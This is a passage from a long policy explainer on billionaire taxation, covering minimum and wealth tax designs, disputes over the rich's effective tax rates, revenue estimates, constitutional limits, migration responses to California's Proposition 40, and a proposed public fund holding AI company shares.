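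In a year when shares grew by 8.7%, the minimum tax that counts gains would collect about as much as the 2% wealth tax. It would collect more than the wealth tax if shares grew faster, and less if they grew more slowly or fell. Saez and Zucman, in their revenue estimate for Sanders, calculate that the average wealth of the top 400 grew by 6.5% a year after inflation from 1982 to 2025. That is between 9% and 10% before inflation, so the two taxes would have raised similar amounts from this group over that period. The 5% wealth tax that Sanders and Khanna want would have raised more than twice as much.

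### Biden's version of the minimum tax

President Biden proposed a 25% minimum tax that counted unrealized gains as income, for people worth more than $100 million. Congress never passed it, but it is the closest thing to a finished design for Newsom's tax, and reporters gave the same threshold for Newsom's plan. The Treasury Department's *General Explanations of the Administration's Fiscal Year 2025 Revenue Proposals* (2024) gives the details.

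The first bill would have been much larger than the table suggests, because it covered all the gains a person had built up. The founder's shares cost her almost nothing, so her first bill would be a quarter of their $11 billion value, or $2.75 billion. She could pay it in nine yearly installments of about $306 million. If the shares reached $12 billion the next year, the total would rise to $3 billion, and she would owe the $250 million difference over five years.

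Under this design, a minimum tax would reach fortunes that already exist, as a wealth tax does.

Each payment would count toward the tax the founder owed when she sold. If she had paid the full $2.75 billion and the shares she still held fell to $6 billion, she would get back about $1.3 billion at today's capital gains rate. The tax would phase in between $100 million and $200 million of wealth. Someone worth $150 million, all of it gain, would owe at most $25 million instead of $37.5 million.

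Biden's plan also covered private companies, whose owners worry about annual appraisals and forced sales. The government would value a stake at the owner's cost or the most recent valuation, such as a funding round, and raise that figure each year by the five-year Treasury rate plus two percentage points. Anyone with less than 20% of their wealth in tradable assets could leave their other assets out of the calculation. When they sold those assets, they would pay the usual tax plus a charge of up to 10% of the gain.

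This would protect startup founders from having to sell shares to pay the tax, but it would also reward people for keeping their companies private. Balkir and colleagues found that private businesses and listed partnerships made up 58% of the top 400's wealth in 2018–20. The Treasury wanted the power to stop people from turning tradable assets into non-tradable ones, and much would have depended on how well it used that power.

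People also disagree about whether unrealized gains are income. *Arguments Against Taxing Unrealized Capital Gains of Very Wealthy Fall Flat*, a defense of Biden's plan by the liberal think tank CBPP, argues that they are, because they make their owners better off and fit a textbook definition of income. The founder's $100 million of spending illustrates how unrealized gains can benefit their owners, but a bank would not lend her the full $11 billion, and the gain could vanish before she sold.

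### What the very rich pay now

Newsom wants billionaires to pay at least the tax rate their workers pay. The findings in Proposition 40 cited rates of 24% for billionaires and 30% for the average taxpayer. Both figures come from a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper by Balkir and colleagues, which covers roughly the 400 richest Americans in 2018–20. The paper puts the rate for people with very high salaries at about 45%.

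The researchers matched 98% of the people on the Forbes lists for 2010–2020 to their tax returns and to the returns of the businesses many of them owned. They counted all federal, state, local and foreign taxes except sales taxes, which are negligible for the very rich. They defined income as wages plus each person's share of business profits, whether or not the business paid those profits out. If the founder's company earned $500 million and she owned a fifth of it, they would add $100 million to her income.

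On this measure, only about 40% of the top 400's income appeared on their individual tax returns. Listed companies they owned paid out 19% of pretax profits as dividends, and their private corporations paid out about 7%. Partnerships and similar businesses, which pass profits straight to their owners for tax purposes, reported tax losses overall even though their accounts showed profits. The main reason is that tax law lets a business deduct the cost of some investments much faster than they wear out.

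The 24% rate leaves out rises in the price of unsold stock, although Common Dreams presented it as counting unrealized gains as income. When Balkir and colleagues counted the growth in people's wealth, the top 400 paid 21.2% over 2010–19 and the population paid 21.5%. But most of those years came before the 2017 tax act, and until 2017 the top 400 also paid about the same rate as everyone else on the main measure, so the comparison is little help in judging whether a gap exists today.

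The White House budget office (OMB) and the Council of Economic Advisers estimated a much lower rate, 8.2%, for the 400 wealthiest families. Their figure covers only the federal individual income tax and counts unrealized gains as income, so it isn't directly comparable to the higher estimate.

#### The critics' corrections

David Splinter, an economist at Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation, thinks the comparison comes out backward. He puts the top 400's rate at 38% and the population's at 25%. The Cato Institute lays out his corrections:

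- Removing capital gains that he thinks the researchers double-counted adds 3 points to the top rate.
- Spreading family fortunes over all the relatives who own them adds 8 points.
- Adding state and local taxes that he believes are missing from the data adds 3 points.
- Counting government benefits as income, and subtracting refundable tax credits from taxes, lowers the population's rate by 5 points.

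The second correction accounts for most of the change at the top. Forbes may list a $10 billion fortune under one name when five siblings own it and file separate returns. Comparing the profits on all $10 billion with one sibling's taxes would make the tax rate look far too low. This error is most likely for listed shares, where Balkir and colleagues relied on Forbes for each person's stake. They estimated private business income for 2019 from the matched people's own returns, so the error is less likely there.

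In *Why do billionaires pay much less tax than the average American?*, Zucman accepts that treating benefits as negative taxes lowers the tax rate for working-class people but says it barely changes the rate for the middle class. So this choice greatly affects whether a billionaire pays a higher rate than a low-paid worker, but has less effect on a comparison with an engineer.

Balkir and colleagues assume that shareholders bear all corporate tax, which accounts for about 9 points of the 24% tax rate they estimate for billionaires. Cato objects that workers bear at least half of it through lower wages. Assigning that share to workers would lower the billionaires' rate, however, which doesn't help the critics' case. Cato gets a higher rate, 30% before any of Splinter's corrections, by leaving out both corporate tax and undistributed profits. On that measure, the founder in the example has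 no income and therefore no tax rate.

McBride adds, in the Tax Foundation's *US Effective Tax Rates Remain Highly Progressive, Despite Some Economists’ Claims*, that 2018–20 was an unusual period, which included the pandemic and followed a law that let businesses deduct equipment at once instead of over several years. A company that deducts a machine today cannot deduct it again, so some of the missing tax should be paid in later years. That is a fair objection to treating 24% as permanent, but McBride also notes that Congress has since made the immediate deduction for equipment permanent, and a growing business can keep postponing tax by buying more.

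McBride also cites Congressional Budget Office figures showing that the top 1% of earners paid 29.8% of their income in federal tax in 2021, compared with 17.4% for the population as a whole. Like the Tax Policy Center's figures for the top fifth, these are based on ranking people by income, not wealth.

In a summary reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *David Splinter on how much tax billionaires pay* (2025), Splinter himself estimates that the top 0.01% by income pay a tax rate of 45%, higher than the rate for the 400 wealthiest. He calls this unsurprising because the tax system targets income, not wealth. So the two sides agree that the wealthiest people pay a lower rate than the highest earners, but disagree about whether the wealthiest also pay a lower rate than ordinary workers.

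Both sides also report that the richest give away about 11% of their income each year. Counting those gifts as taxes raises the top 400's rate to 35% in Balkir and colleagues' figures. Whether to count them is a value judgment, since donors choose where the money goes.

Newsom wrote that a delivery driver "can" pay a higher tax rate than the founder of the company, which is true of some founders in some years. Zucman estimates that Jeff Bezos paid 15% in 2018, including his share of Amazon's taxes. Whether the claim holds for billionaires on average depends on which of these corrections is right.

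Even if Balkir and colleagues are right, closing the gap they found would not raise a great deal. The 367 households in their top group had about $8 billion each and paid 1.3% of that in tax every year, roughly $38 billion in total. Raising their tax rate from 24% of income to 30% would have raised about another $10 billion a year. These households' wealth has roughly doubled since, so the increase might now raise $20 billion a year, plus more from people worth between $100 million and $1 billion. To raise much larger sums, Congress would have to tax gains in share prices, which the study's measure of income leaves out.

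### Why loans are a small part of the problem

Feedbagel's *Finance roundup* (2026) reports that Newsom was targeting "buy, borrow, die" by 2 July. The best evidence on borrowing suggests that this is a poor first target if the aim is to raise revenue.

In *The Rich's Real Tax Trick Isn't 'Buy, Borrow, Die'*, Fox and Liscow used two decades of household data to measure borrowing by the wealthiest 1% of Americans. Each year, these households borrowed the equivalent of 1% to 2% of their economic income, which includes unrealized gains. Their unrealized gains were 20 to 40 times as large as their borrowing. The founder in the example borrows a tenth as much as she gains, so she borrows more heavily than these households did.

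Most rich people do not need the loans because they receive more in salaries, dividends, interest, business profits and asset sales than they spend. They save the difference while their other assets grow untaxed, which Fox and Liscow call "buy, save, die".

The wealthiest 1% includes more than a million households, most of them worth far less than $100 million. Billionaires could behave differently, but the figures for the very top are similar. Equitable Growth's *Closing the billionaire borrowing loophole*, which proposes a loan tax, estimates that the ultra-wealthy people the tax would cover owed about $260 billion in April 2024. Roughly $140 billion of that represented unrealized gains they had turned into cash. *Taxing Capital Gains at Death at a Rate Higher Than During Life* (Rosenthal and McClelland 2025) estimates that people worth more than $100 million held $13.4 trillion of unrealized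 gains. The two groups may not match exactly, but the ultra-wealthy seem to have turned only about 1% of their unrealized gains into cash by borrowing.

Khanna's complaint that a tax on loans would raise little is therefore correct. But Newsom's complaint is partly about fairness, and a loan tax does better on that ground. It would reach borrowers who spend lavishly while reporting no income. The government could apply it without valuing a company, because the bank and the borrower have already agreed on the loan amount. Fox and Liscow support such a tax but rank it well below other reforms.

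Their own first choice is to raise the rates on income that the government already taxes, including realized capital gains. They say a few percentage points would bring in hundreds of billions of dollars. Higher rates would not reach the founder, who reports no income, but they would reach the more typical rich household, which has plenty of income to tax.

The step-up limits how far Congress could take that approach with capital gains. The Joint Committee on Taxation estimates that revenue would fall if the rate went above roughly 30% and nothing else changed, according to the Center for American Progress. Owners would hold more of their assets until death to escape the tax. If Congress taxed gains at death, waiting would no longer avoid the tax, and a higher rate could raise more. Rosenthal and McClelland would go further and tax gains at a higher rate at death than during life, to give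 people a reason to sell earlier.

### How much money the plan could raise

No one has published a revenue estimate for Newsom's plan, and no one could without a rate and a definition of income. Several similar designs do have estimates:

| Newsom's item | Closest design with an estimate | Revenue over about ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum tax, if it covers only realized income | The 2012 Buffett Rule | $47 billion |
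| Minimum tax, if it counts unrealized gains | Biden's 25% minimum tax | $503 billion |
| Ending the "lifestyle loan" | Taxes on borrowing against gains | $100 billion to $147 billion |
| New inheritance rules | Taxing large gains at death, with higher rates on top earners' gains | $289 billion |
| Pre-2017 corporate tax rates | A 28% rate, halfway from 21% to 35% | $1.35 trillion |

The first two rows show how much revenue depends on the definition that Newsom left out. The Joint Committee on Taxation made the $47 billion estimate in 2012, when it assumed that tax rates on the rich were about to rise anyway. A similar rule might raise more today, but probably still far less than a tax that counted gains.

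The $503 billion estimate for Biden's tax is also much less than a quarter of the $13.4 trillion in gains it targeted, which would be more than $3.3 trillion. Some of the difference comes from the tax's design, since owners of mostly private assets could opt out and every payment would reduce later taxes on the same gains. The Treasury presumably also expected people to avoid some of the tax. It made the estimate in early 2024, and the rise in share prices since then would push the number up.

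The loan taxes in the third row differ considerably in design. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropy that favors the idea, cites an estimate of $100 billion for an 8% charge on borrowing, which would cost the founder $8 million on her $100 million loan. It also cites a range of $102 billion to $147 billion from the Budget Lab at Yale. The proposal published by Equitable Growth would raise an estimated $102 billion, but $56 billion of that is a one-time tax on existing loans, and the total assumes the much higher tax rates that Biden wanted. At the current 23.8% rate, it would raise closer to $60 billion.

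Adding up the rows would overstate the total. A fair tax on the founder's loans, or on her gains at death, would have to give her credit for any minimum tax she had already paid on those gains.

The corporate estimate, listed in NSTP's summary for tax preparers, *Treasury Releases Fiscal 2025 Greenbook*, is much larger than the others. Doubling it for a full return to 35% would give $2.7 trillion. That is probably too high, because companies would try harder to shift profits abroad as the rate rose, and because the Treasury's figure also includes a higher tax on foreign profits. The Congressional Budget Office has estimated that each percentage point would raise about $136 billion over a decade, which would come to $1.9 trillion for the return to 35%.

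#### What the programs would cost

Newsom gives no cost for any of the programs he wants to fund, but older proposals offer a rough guide to the three largest:

- In 2021 the Congressional Budget Office put a permanent version of the Democrats' child care and preschool plan at about $750 billion over ten years.
- Sanders's 2019 plan to end tuition at public colleges and trade schools would have cost the federal government at least $48 billion a year, or $480 billion over a decade.
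- Reversing the Medicaid cuts in the 2025 budget law would cost roughly $900 billion over ten years. Newsom says only that he would fund health care, so he could mean more or less than this.

Together these come to about $2.1 trillion, and the first two would cost more at today's prices. Even at its highest yield, the minimum tax would cover less than a quarter of that total. Adding the loan and inheritance changes might bring the share to two-fifths. Most of the money would have to come from the higher corporate rate, which Newsom mentions in half a sentence of his essay.

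That would put some of the burden on workers, who bear a quarter of the corporate tax under a Congressional Budget Office assumption cited by Balkir and colleagues. Their share of the $1.9 trillion would be $475 billion, nearly as much as the Treasury expected from Biden's entire minimum tax. Ordinary shareholders, including people with retirement accounts, would bear some of the rest. Newsom could probably raise enough for a version of his programs, but billionaires would not be the only people paying for them.

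### What the Constitution allows

Turley bases his objection to a federal wealth tax on the rule that Congress must divide direct taxes among the states by population. The Sixteenth Amendment exempted income taxes from this rule in 1913. The rule would make a wealth tax almost unworkable. Suppose two states have ten million people each, and billionaires hold $1 trillion in one and $10 billion in the other. To raise $40 billion from the two states, Congress would have to collect $20 billion from each, which would require a 2% tax in the first and a 200% tax in the second.

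A minimum tax on realized income is plainly an income tax, but it is uncertain whether Congress can also tax unrealized gains as income. In 1920 the Supreme Court held in *Eisner v. Macomber* that a shareholder who received extra shares in the same company had no income, because she had not taken anything out of her investment. Later decisions weakened that reasoning but never settled whether the Constitution requires a gain to be realized before it can be taxed as income.

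*Moore v. United States* (2024) gave the Court a chance to settle the question. Charles and Kathleen Moore had put $40,000 into an Indian company that sold tools to farmers. The company reinvested its profits, so the Moores received no dividends. The 2017 tax act then imposed a one-time tax on Americans with large stakes in such companies, based on their share of the undistributed profits, and the Moores owed about $15,000. They argued that they had no income to tax.

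The Court ruled against them seven to two, but on narrow grounds. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for the majority, reasoned that the company itself had realized income and that Congress could attribute it to the shareholders, as it has long done with partnerships. The majority said it was not deciding whether Congress could tax appreciation, wealth or net worth.

Taxing the founder's $1 billion gain is harder to defend than taxing the Moores. Their company had earned the money, whereas her gain is a rise in what investors will pay for her shares, and neither she nor her company has received it. Four justices wrote or joined opinions saying that the Constitution requires realization, though two of them voted with the government on other grounds. Only Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson wrote separately to cast doubt on that requirement. Opponents of Newsom's tax would therefore have needed to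 win over just one more member of the 2024 Court.

Defenders of a tax on unrealized gains could point out that Congress already taxes some gains before a sale. Traders in certain futures contracts pay tax each year on the change in the contracts' value, and very rich people who renounce their citizenship can owe tax as if they had sold everything. Opponents would answer that futures traders can withdraw their gains in cash each day, and that giving up citizenship is a choice.

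A wealth tax would be harder to defend under the Constitution. The founder would owe it even in a year when her shares fell, so the government could not easily call it a tax on income. The majority in *Moore* also described direct taxes as generally those on persons or property, and net worth measures property. Supporters rely on *Hylton v. United States* (1796), in which the Court upheld a carriage tax that was not apportioned among the states by population, and several justices suggested that only taxes on land and on each person counted as direct. Even on that view, a tax on net worth might have to leave out land.

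Congress would have a stronger constitutional case for taxing the founder when she borrowed or died. Zachary Liscow, a law professor at Yale, argued on the Tax Notes podcast that someone who borrows against gains has in effect turned them into cash and realized income. The Court has also long treated estate taxes as taxes on the transfer of property, which Congress does not have to apportion among the states. Congress could avoid that question by having heirs keep the founder's original cost for tax purposes when they inherit her shares. They would then owe about $850 million in tax when they sold the $3.6 billion of stock to repay the founder's bank, and they would owe tax on the remaining gains when they sold the other shares.

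## Whether billionaires would leave to avoid the tax

Newsom's case for a federal tax depends on how easily billionaires could avoid a state one. Economists argued about this throughout the campaign over Proposition 40, and two teams' estimates of what the measure would raise differed by more than $70 billion.

### Two estimates of the same tax

Joshua Rauh, Benjamin Jaros and three colleagues produced the pessimistic estimate for the Hoover Institution, a right-leaning research center at Stanford. They expected the tax to raise about $30 billion. After subtracting the income tax that departing billionaires would stop paying, they estimated a net loss to the state of $38.9 billion, Newsweek reported.

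Boll, Saez and Zucman (2026), in *California Billionaires*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, expected about $100 billion and only small losses of income tax. The Legislative Analyst's Office came out between the two:

| | Hoover team | Boll and colleagues | Legislative Analyst's Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-time revenue | About $30 billion | $104 billion, or $89 billion if more people left in time | "Tens of billions" |
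| Billionaires' current state income tax | $3.3 billion to $5.8 billion a year | About $3.2 billion a year | No figure |
| Income tax lost to departures | About $69 billion in today's money | $0.15 billion to $0.56 billion a year | Probably under $1 billion a year |
| How long the loss lasts | Permanently | Temporarily, if no new wealth tax follows | Not specified |

The teams disagree about who had left by the residence date of 1 January 2026. The Hoover Institution's *Prop 40*, a guide for voters, counts six billionaires who publicly left in the 77 days after the union filed the measure, taking $536 billion with them, close to 30% of the wealth the state hoped to tax. Boll and colleagues regard most of these moves as unfinished. California expects departing residents to have moved most of their personal and business lives, and the final text of the measure appeared only five weeks before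 the residence date. If Larry Page and three others did leave in time, Boll and colleagues' main revenue estimate would fall to $89 billion.

Even if all six succeeded, the same method would give roughly $80 billion, so the publicized departures explain only about a third of the gap. *The Fiscal Losses from California's Billionaire Tax Act*, an essay on an earlier version of the Hoover estimate, explains more of it. The six departures reduced expected revenue from $94.2 billion to $67.5 billion. The Hoover team then assumed, based on studies of European wealth taxes, that many others had left without publicity, which lowered the estimate to $40 billion. For the revised figure of $30 billion, the team reduced the remaining wealth to account for the risk that the tax would fail in court, so a good part of the gap seems to come from a prediction about how judges would rule.

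The essay is also right that supporters' first projection of $100 billion mistakenly included about $12 billion from Larry Ellison, the founder of Oracle, who had moved to Hawaii in 2020. Boll and colleagues leave him out and still reach $104 billion, partly because California billionaires' wealth rose 12% in the first half of 2026.

The net result depends more on how long the income tax loss lasts than on how many billionaires leave. The Hoover team treated the loss as permanent and growing. Boll and colleagues calculate that, at the team's discount rate of 1.5%, this assumption multiplies a single year's loss by 67. A loss of $1 billion a year would count as $67 billion if it lasted forever, but about $5 billion if it lasted five years.

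Boll and colleagues say it is a mistake to treat the loss as permanent. They argue that leaving after the residence date makes sense only for someone who expects another wealth tax. If the state did impose another, it would collect revenue that the Hoover team does not count. If it did not, people would have less reason to stay away, and new fortunes would replace the old ones.

Jaros responds that what billionaires expect matters more than the wording of the law. He told Paviour (2026), in *Will California's Billionaire Tax Pay Off?*, that they would almost certainly expect a second tax if the first passed. California's history helps his argument. Voters approved a temporary income tax increase on high earners in 2012, extended it in 2016, and made it permanent on the same ballot that included Proposition 40. But if no second tax came, that expectation should weaken over the decades, and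 the minus $38.9 billion figure depends on losses that far ahead.

The teams also disagree about how much income tax billionaires pay. Both started from state figures on top earners and scaled them down, because the wealthiest people do not have the highest incomes. In its central case, the Hoover team assumes the wealthiest have 78% as much income as the top earners. Boll and colleagues use 50%, which is better supported because it comes from the study that matched the Forbes 400 to their tax returns.

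Jared Walczak's study, which CalTax publicized in *Wealth Tax Would Cost State More Than $3.5 Billion*, predicts much larger losses. City Journal gives the range as $3.53 billion to $4.49 billion a year, including sales and other taxes. Even the low end exceeds Boll and colleagues' estimate of what all of California's billionaires pay in state income tax. They trace the difference mainly to Walczak's assumption that billionaires' taxable income equals 2.25% of their wealth. They found a rate of 0.38% in 2025 for the company stock of Page, Sergey Brin and Mark Zuckerberg.

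Billionaires pay about 2.4% of California's income tax, which weakens Newsom's warning about schools and health care. Households with incomes above $5 million pay about 21%, according to City Journal, but most of them would have owed nothing under Proposition 40. The budget would be in serious trouble only if the tax also drove away people well below the threshold, and neither team has measured whether it would.

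### What Page, Brin and Zuckerberg did

Larry Page is the clearest case of a billionaire who moved. He began cutting ties with California in 2025 and spent $173 million on homes in Miami, according to Lake's *Larry Page could dodge nearly $15 billion in taxes after leaving California* (2026). Boll and colleagues concede that he may have left in time to avoid the one-time tax. If so, the state would lose nearly $15 billion from that tax. The income tax at stake is much smaller, because Page paid California an average of $76 million a year on his Alphabet wealth from 2019 to 2025.

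Brin's position was less certain. He reportedly split his time between Nevada and California and still worked at Alphabet's Silicon Valley offices, so the state would have had a strong claim that he had never left. Rogelberg estimated in *Google co-founder Sergey Brin has now spent $100 million* that Brin could owe $13 billion. The Hoover guide argues that people sure of winning their residency disputes would not have spent so much to defeat the measure. That is fair, but even a little doubt would have justified Brin's spending. Cutting his chance of paying $13 billion by one percentage point would have been worth $130 million, more than the $102 million he spent.

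Because the tax was defeated, no court will need to decide whether either man left in time. About $28 billion depended on the answer, nearly as much as the Hoover team's total revenue estimate.

Someone with several homes can try to leave quickly. Uber cofounder Travis Kalanick had owned a house in Austin for five years when he made it his main residence two weeks before the deadline, which could have saved him $180 million, according to *Billionaire Uber cofounder Travis Kalanick moved to Texas* (Lake, 2026). Jeff Hoopes, a tax researcher at the University of North Carolina who reviewed both teams' work, told Paviour that residency for such people depends on documenting their ties to California, since they "have houses everywhere".

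Zuckerberg bought property in Florida but agreed in October to stay in California. He had told Meta's board that the tax might force him to sell voting shares and that he was thinking of moving. Under the deal, he receives nonvoting shares and promises to live in California, or wherever Meta has its headquarters, for eight years, according to Reuters' *Meta strikes deal to keep Zuckerberg in California after wealth tax concerns* (2026). He can immediately sell shares equal to a tenth of his economic stake. Those shares are worth about $22 billion, which would have covered a tax bill of just over $11 billion even after income tax on the sale.

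Associated Press' *Zuckerberg makes deal with Meta* (2026) reported that the union called the deal "the nail in the coffin" for claims that billionaires were fleeing. The deal is weaker evidence than that. Zuckerberg almost certainly lived in California on the residence date, so moving in October would probably not have spared him the tax. He can also leave early if "material unforeseen circumstances" make it advisable. The deal suggests that he cared strongly about keeping control of Meta, and that a tax he could pay without losing votes would have given him less reason to go.

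Jensen Huang of Nvidia had no such arrangement and said he would stay despite a possible $8 billion tax bill, according to *Larry Page, Sergey Brin, and Peter Thiel All Fled California's Billionaire Tax* (Tiarsmith, 2026).

These cases don't show what share of billionaires leave, because newspapers rarely cover those who stay. The moves also had motives other than the tax. Ellison, for example, left years before anyone proposed Proposition 40. In April 2026 Forbes listed seven billionaires who had moved or might, out of about 250 in the state. But the seven included three of the four richest, and Page and Brin alone held almost a quarter of the total wealth of the 250, so a state wealth tax can lose much of its revenue even if nearly all of its taxpayers stay.

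### What studies of taxes and migration found

The closest American evidence concerns state estate taxes, which some states charge in addition to the federal one. Enrico Moretti and Daniel Wilson found that such a tax, which takes an average of 8.25% of a billionaire's wealth, reduces the number of Forbes 400 members who die in a state by 35%. Boll and colleagues scale that effect down to a 5% tax and estimate that the state would lose 21% of its tax base (the wealth it can tax).

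They think this overstates the response to Proposition 40, because retired people move more easily and an estate tax gives them years to plan. But it may be a better guide to the next attempt, now that Proposition 42 restricts retroactive taxes.

Spain and Switzerland have regional wealth taxes, so economists can compare places with different rates. After every Spanish region except Madrid introduced a wealth tax, the number of wealthy taxpayers in Madrid rose by 7.5% relative to other regions. In both countries, an annual wealth tax of one percentage point shrinks the tax base by roughly 10% because people move away. In some of the Spanish moves, taxpayers falsely claimed to live at a second home.

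Boll and colleagues use that 10% to work out how high an annual state wealth tax could go before raising it further would reduce revenue. If *t* is the tax rate and *e* is the share of the base that leaves for each unit of tax, a small increase in the rate adds revenue in proportion to 1 − *et*. With *e* equal to 10, revenue rises until the rate reaches 10% a year. At a 1% rate, the state would still collect 88% of what it would get if nobody moved, because departures would reduce wealth tax revenue by 10% and lost income tax would cost the equivalent of another 2%.

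The Hoover team uses the same Swiss estimate of taxpayers' response but reaches a much more pessimistic result, mainly because it treats the one-time 5% tax as if people expected to pay it every year. Both teams extrapolate too far from the evidence. The Spanish and Swiss studies cover thousands of millionaires facing modest annual taxes, and their average response is a poor guide when two people own almost a quarter of the tax base.

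Research on income taxes finds that few people move in response to higher rates. In *Behavioral Responses to State Income Taxation of High Earners*, Rauh and Shyu (2019) used California tax records to study the state's 2012 increase, which raised rates by up to three percentage points. An extra 0.8% of households in the new top bracket left California the next year. Changes in behavior still eliminated about 45% of the expected revenue in the first year, mostly because people who stayed reported less income.

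David Gamage, who helped write Proposition 40, points to Massachusetts and Washington, where recent taxes on high incomes and capital gains raised more than forecasters had predicted. Those results rule out a collapse in revenue, but a strong stock market could have offset the revenue lost from a fair number of departures.

These studies support a weaker claim than Newsom's. A state that taxed wealth would lose some of it, perhaps a great deal if the very richest left, but it could probably still collect most of a modest annual tax. Newsom can fairly say that a federal tax would lose less wealth than a state tax.

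### Why it is harder to leave the country

The United States taxes its citizens even when they live abroad, while almost every other country taxes people according to where they live. When Norway raised its wealth tax in 2022, dozens of rich Norwegians moved to Switzerland. An American who moved there would still have to file a US tax return and owe US tax on worldwide income, usually with a credit for income tax paid abroad. Boll and colleagues expect a federal wealth tax to apply to citizens abroad in the same way.

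Americans who move abroad still owe federal tax unless they give up citizenship, and giving it up can trigger the exit tax. The exit tax generally applies to anyone with a net worth of at least $2 million, large recent income tax bills or unpaid tax obligations. The law treats them as if they had sold everything they owned the day before they gave up citizenship. They owe income tax on gains above roughly $900,000, at a top rate of 23.8% for long-held shares. They can postpone the tax on an asset until they sell it if they give the government security and pay interest.

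The founder in the earlier examples, with $11 billion in shares that cost her almost nothing, would owe about $2.6 billion if she left. Her first bill under Biden's minimum tax would have been $2.75 billion, so leaving would save her very little on her existing gains. But she would avoid tax on the shares' future growth, which under the minimum tax would be about $220 million if they grew by 8% the next year.

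The exit tax would be a weaker deterrent to leaving under the wealth tax that Sanders and Khanna want. At 5%, the founder would owe about $550 million a year, so the wealth tax saved by leaving would cover the exit tax within five years. Warren's wealth tax bill addressed this by adding a 40% charge on the net worth above $50 million of anyone who renounced their citizenship.

#### Gaps in the exit tax

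The largest gap in the exit tax is that it does not cover gains made after someone gives up citizenship. Eduardo Saverin, a Facebook cofounder living in Singapore, gave up his US citizenship in 2011, months before the company went public. The tax covered his gain up to that point, when Facebook was private and harder to value, but not the enormous growth since. Founders who expect their companies to become far more valuable therefore have the most to gain from leaving early.

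People who held two citizenships from birth can be exempt from the exit tax if they live in their other country, pay tax there and have spent little time in the United States. The tax covers green card holders only if they have had the card for at least eight of the past 15 years, so a foreign founder who arrived recently can leave without paying it. Certain trusts are also excluded from the pretend sale, but the government withholds 30% of the taxable part of later payments to the person who left.

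An American who later receives a large gift or inheritance from someone who left under these rules can owe 40% of it in tax. The founder would therefore struggle to avoid tax by moving abroad alone and passing her shares to children in California.

Americans can avoid some federal income tax without giving up citizenship by moving to Puerto Rico. Those who genuinely live there generally owe no federal income tax on income from the island, which can include the growth in their shares after they arrive. The island's government has used low tax rates to attract mainland investors. Congress would have to close this route for a national minimum tax to cover Americans who move there.

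#### How many people renounce

The government's list of people giving up US citizenship had about 6,700 names in 2020, a record, and about 4,800 in 2024. Renouncing is rare, given that several million Americans live abroad. The list doesn't include wealth or motives, and many of the people on it had probably lived in other countries for years and were tired of filing US tax returns.

Very few billionaires are known to have renounced their citizenship, but this is weaker evidence than it seems of how they would respond to a new tax. The founder has little reason to leave under current law because of the step-up in basis at death, but an annual tax on her gains would give her one.

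Enforcement is another weakness. The Treasury's inspector general for tax administration found in 2020 that many people who had renounced their citizenship had not filed the required form, and that the IRS had no central program to pursue them. Billionaires are easier to track than most, at least while their wealth is in listed companies.

### Avoiding the tax without moving

In Switzerland, a one-percentage-point rise in the wealth tax cut the wealth that people reported by 43%, and moves accounted for only about a quarter of that drop. Newsom's federal tax would greatly reduce the incentive to move, but taxpayers would still have other ways to report less wealth or smaller gains.

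Billionaires could also reduce the tax without leaving, by reporting lower values for their assets. An owner with $120 million in a private business can put it into a family partnership and argue that each share is worth 30% less, because no relative could easily sell one to an outsider. That would reduce the reported value to $84 million, below a $100 million threshold. This is much harder to do with listed shares, which made up about 65% of California billionaires' wealth at the end of 2025.

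A founder can also delay an event that reveals a company's value, such as a funding round. Anthropic's funding round in February 2026 valued it at $380 billion, and the one in May at $965 billion. A 1% stake would have risen from $3.8 billion to about $9.7 billion on paper. If the second round had come after the valuation date of a one-time tax, the owner might have avoided tax on the increase. An annual tax would cover the increase the following year, so delaying the round would mostly postpone the tax.

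California as a whole showed no sign of such delays. Boll and colleagues report that the state's startups received 82% of US startup investment in the first half of 2026, compared with an average of 48% from 2006 to 2024. A few AI companies, chiefly Anthropic and OpenAI, account for most of that increase, so delays by smaller companies might not show up in the statewide share.

Billionaires could also use trusts to avoid the tax. A founder might give shares to a trust for her children while the shares are worth little, so that the gift uses little of her lifetime exemption from gift tax. If Congress taxed only what she owned directly, the tax would not cover the shares' later growth. Congress could instead count the trust's assets as hers, or tax large trusts separately, as Proposition 40 would have done with some of them.

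Charitable giving would be harder to deal with. From 2019 to 2025, Page, Brin, Zuckerberg and Huang gave $17.4 billion of stock to foundations and donor-advised funds (charitable accounts whose donors recommend the grants), while realizing only $11.8 billion in capital gains. Donors can deduct such gifts within limits and owe no tax on the shares' growth. They give up the money but often keep a large say in how it is spent, and a founder who controls a foundation may also keep influence over how its shares are voted.

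## How a fund could get AI shares and what it would pay

The tax on billionaires could pay for the public equity fund, though Newsom never connects the two in his essay. The government could also borrow the money, have companies pay a tax in stock, accept donated shares, or ask for shares when it gives companies money. The method determines who bears the cost and how likely a court is to stop the plan.

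What the fund could pay depends mostly on the size of its stake. The table starts from the $14 trillion total that Sanders's estimate implies, applies the 5% yearly payout in his bill to three stakes and divides the money among 340 million people:

| Stake | Value | New shares per 100 existing ones, if companies issue them | Yearly payout | Payout per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $700 billion | 5.3 | $35 billion | $103 |
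| 10% | $1.4 trillion | 11.1 | $70 billion | $206 |
| 50% | $7 trillion | 100 | $350 billion | $1,029 |

### Buying shares

The government could buy listed shares on the stock market and join the funding rounds of private companies. This has the lowest legal risk, because the sellers are willing and receive the market price.

Buying a 5% stake would also cost more than the $503 billion that the Treasury expected Biden's minimum tax to raise over ten years. All of that revenue would buy about 3.6% of the industry and leave nothing for child care or college. The fund would start slowly. If Congress put in $50 billion a year and share prices stayed flat, the fund would hold $250 billion after five years and could pay each person $37 a year.

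Borrowing would deliver the whole stake at once, but interest at 4.5% on a $700 billion debt would be $31.5 billion a year. That would leave $3.5 billion of the payout, or about $10 per person. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* notes that countries usually create sovereign wealth funds to invest a surplus, which the United States does not have.

The market price of AI shares already reflects the profits investors expect, so a fund that paid that price would do better than an ordinary investment only if the companies beat those expectations. The fund could still be useful as insurance, since the shares might rise if AI replaced workers faster than investors had foreseen.

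### A one-time tax paid in stock

With a tax paid in stock, the government spends nothing and existing shareholders bear the cost. Someone with $10,000 of AI shares in a retirement account would lose about $500 to a 5% tax and $5,000 to Sanders's 50% tax. Axios asks whether this takes money from the people the bill is meant to help. Payments of $1,029 a year would make up the $5,000 loss in about five years, provided the payments arrived and the shares kept their value.

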